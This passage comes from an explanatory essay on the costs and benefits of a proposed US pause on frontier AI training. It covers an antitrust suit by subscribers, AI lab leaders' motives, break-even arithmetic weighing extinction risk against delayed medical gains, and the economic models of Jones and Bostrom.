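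A pause would do much less immediate harm. Customers committed to one supplier would have the most to lose. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments and no right to cancel. By June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver. Some of them would have to keep paying for a model that had stopped improving.

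### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

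The main evidence is what the companies' leaders said in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed it within nine hours. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

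The companies have a good defence on the facts. Antitrust law requires an agreement, and four executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily agreed to do anything. The plaintiffs also sued six days after the essay appeared, when it would have been hard to show that anyone's subscription had got worse.

If there was an agreement, though, a safety motive might not excuse it under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed buildings. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions, and Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one.

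The Sanders-Casar pause would avoid the legal difficulty, because companies that stop training when Congress orders them to have not made a private agreement. Subscribers would still get slower improvements, but they could not sue anyone over them.

### Why laboratory leaders ask for a slowdown

Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. The statement did not ask for a pause. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

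An example with two equal companies shows how that pressure works. The numbers are made up, and each is one company's expected profit in billions of dollars after subtracting its share of accident losses.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 7 | 1 |
| Company races | 10 | 4 |

Each company earns $3 billion more by racing, whatever its rival does. Yet they earn only $4 billion each if both race, compared with $7 billion each if both slow down. Both would therefore welcome a rule that bound them equally, even if neither would slow down alone. Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Irish Times (2026).

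Many people suspect a more selfish motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale days before its June appeal. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the company had in February dropped its own commitment to pause. Critics have long accused it of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by saying how dangerous they are. A rule that stops everyone from spending money on competition can also raise profits, as cigarette companies found in 1971.

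David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). This is a poor test of sincerity, because in the example above a sincere company would also refuse to slow down alone. A better test is whether a company supports a specific rule that would cost it a lot of money. None of the four leaders' companies has endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. That is some evidence of sincerity, though companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

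The leaders may well be both worried and self-interested. Their motives matter more in deciding who should write the rules than in deciding whether to slow down.

### The benefits people would wait for

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think-tank whose donors include technology companies, has objected that a halt would deprive people of advances in medicine, education and productivity. The AI news site Unite.AI made a similar case in an open letter, but it published the letter before the bill had a text, so it could not consider the 10^25 threshold.

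Amodei wants to slow AI development, but he also makes a strong case for speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, even a one-year pause would lead to many preventable deaths.

Most specialised medical AI is too small to fall under the pause, so a pause would mainly delay what larger general-purpose models might add, such as agents that plan and run whole research programmes. Human trials would limit the gains from those agents, because a drug usually spends years in trials however quickly it is discovered.

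Much of AI's benefit to education depends on how schools use the models they already have. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different versions of GPT-4 for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, and a school could make that change during a pause.

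Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an assistant built on a GPT-3 model helped customer-support workers resolve about 15% more problems an hour. Businesses will take years to make full use of today's models, so a short pause would reduce their productivity gains less than one might expect from the pace of new releases.

### A break-even case

Suppose a pause delays AI's medical benefits by exactly one year and cuts the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage point. There are about 8.2 billion people, so the reduction in risk saves, on average:

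0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million lives

The pause breaks even if AI medicine, once in full use, would prevent 8.2 million deaths a year, or 13% of the total of about 62 million. The benefits would arrive gradually, but delaying them all by a year loses one year of the full benefit in total.

The more deaths AI would prevent, the more a one-year pause has to reduce the risk:

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost by waiting a year | Cut in extinction risk needed |
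|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| 13% | 8.2 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |

These numbers are small compared with the risks that worried researchers describe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, expects a reduction of 1 percentage point, which is enough to justify the pause in every row. There would be no reduction to expect if the danger were imaginary. The Internet Governance Project (2026), an academic group, has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If that research is right, waiting would lose lives without reducing the risk of extinction.

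Counting every life saved equally, regardless of age, favours faster AI development over a pause. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, whereas a cure for a disease of old age might give a patient 12 more. The pause in the example saves 328 million years of life. To save as many, AI would have to prevent 44% of a year's deaths, compared with 13% when lives are counted equally.

Counting future generations strengthens the case for caution. If about 12 billion people will be born over the next century, a cut of 0.1 percentage point also preserves 12 million of those lives on average. That brings the total to about 20 million, or a third of a year's deaths, excluding anyone born later.

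But the pause might also raise the risk, for example by letting a less careful developer abroad take the lead. The 0.1 therefore has to be a net figure. A pause with a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.3 points and a 40% chance of raising it by 0.2 would achieve it:

0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.1

If the two chances were 40% and 60% instead, the expected benefit would be zero.

### Growth, long life and extinction

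The example leaves out money. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, included it in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society chooses how many years, T, to use it before stopping for good. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If every 10% rise in consumption is equally welcome, however rich people already are, society should maximise:

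e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

The first part is the chance of surviving and the second is the value of being alive. Each additional year adds 0.1 to that value but carries a 1% risk of losing all of it, so society should stop when the value, 6 + 0.1T, reaches 10, which happens after 40 years. By then people would be 55 times richer and would have run a 33% risk of extinction.

The answer changes drastically if extra money matters less to people as they get richer. Under a common alternative assumption, in which doubling someone's income halves the value of each further percentage gain, the best stopping point comes after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%, because rich people have more to lose and gain less from another pay rise. Jones found that people should accept much more risk for longer lives, since extra years don't lose their value in the same way.

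Nick Bostrom took that idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counted only the interests of people now alive and supposed that superintelligence could stop ageing. Someone who kept the death rate of a healthy young adult would live about 1,400 years on average, compared with the 40 or so that people can expect now. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when:

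(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any p below about 97%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

This doesn't mean people should accept a 97% risk if waiting would reduce it. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before full deployment, because safety work is most useful once there is a nearly finished system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

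On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent ban is a terrible choice, because everyone now alive would die anyway. The case against the ban is weaker if superintelligence would not stop ageing, or if future generations count. A parent might reasonably refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of killing their children, even if winning meant living for centuries. The Sanders-Casar pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it would start when the bill became law, whether or not that was the most useful time to pause.

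### The regulator and other countries

The public might also have to pay for the new AI department, which would have Cabinet rank, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a committee has approved it, so existing agencies are the best guide for now. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs about $1 billion a year, which is less than a week of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and it recovers most of that in fees from the companies it regulates. The Food and Drug Administration costs about $7 billion a year.

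In 2025 Jones estimated that spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk could be worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, far more than any likely regulator would cost. But the spending is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk, and the department could struggle to hire people who know how to do that. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and a senior AI researcher can earn several times that. Congress would probably have to allow higher pay.

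Countries without frontier developers have no vote on the Sanders-Casar bill, though extinction would kill their people too. They would also wait longer for new medicines, but in the poorest countries a lack of new medicines is often not the main problem. Cheap antibiotics usually cure tuberculosis, but it still kills more than a million people a year because many patients aren't diagnosed or don't finish their treatment. AI might help with both problems, and existing models may be good enough for much of that work.

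Some of these countries could gain from a delay. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. Better AI might soon do this work more cheaply, and a pause would give them more time to find other jobs. But under the precursor ban, a hospital in Manila that relied on an American model could suddenly lose access to it and have to choose between a weaker model and a Chinese one.
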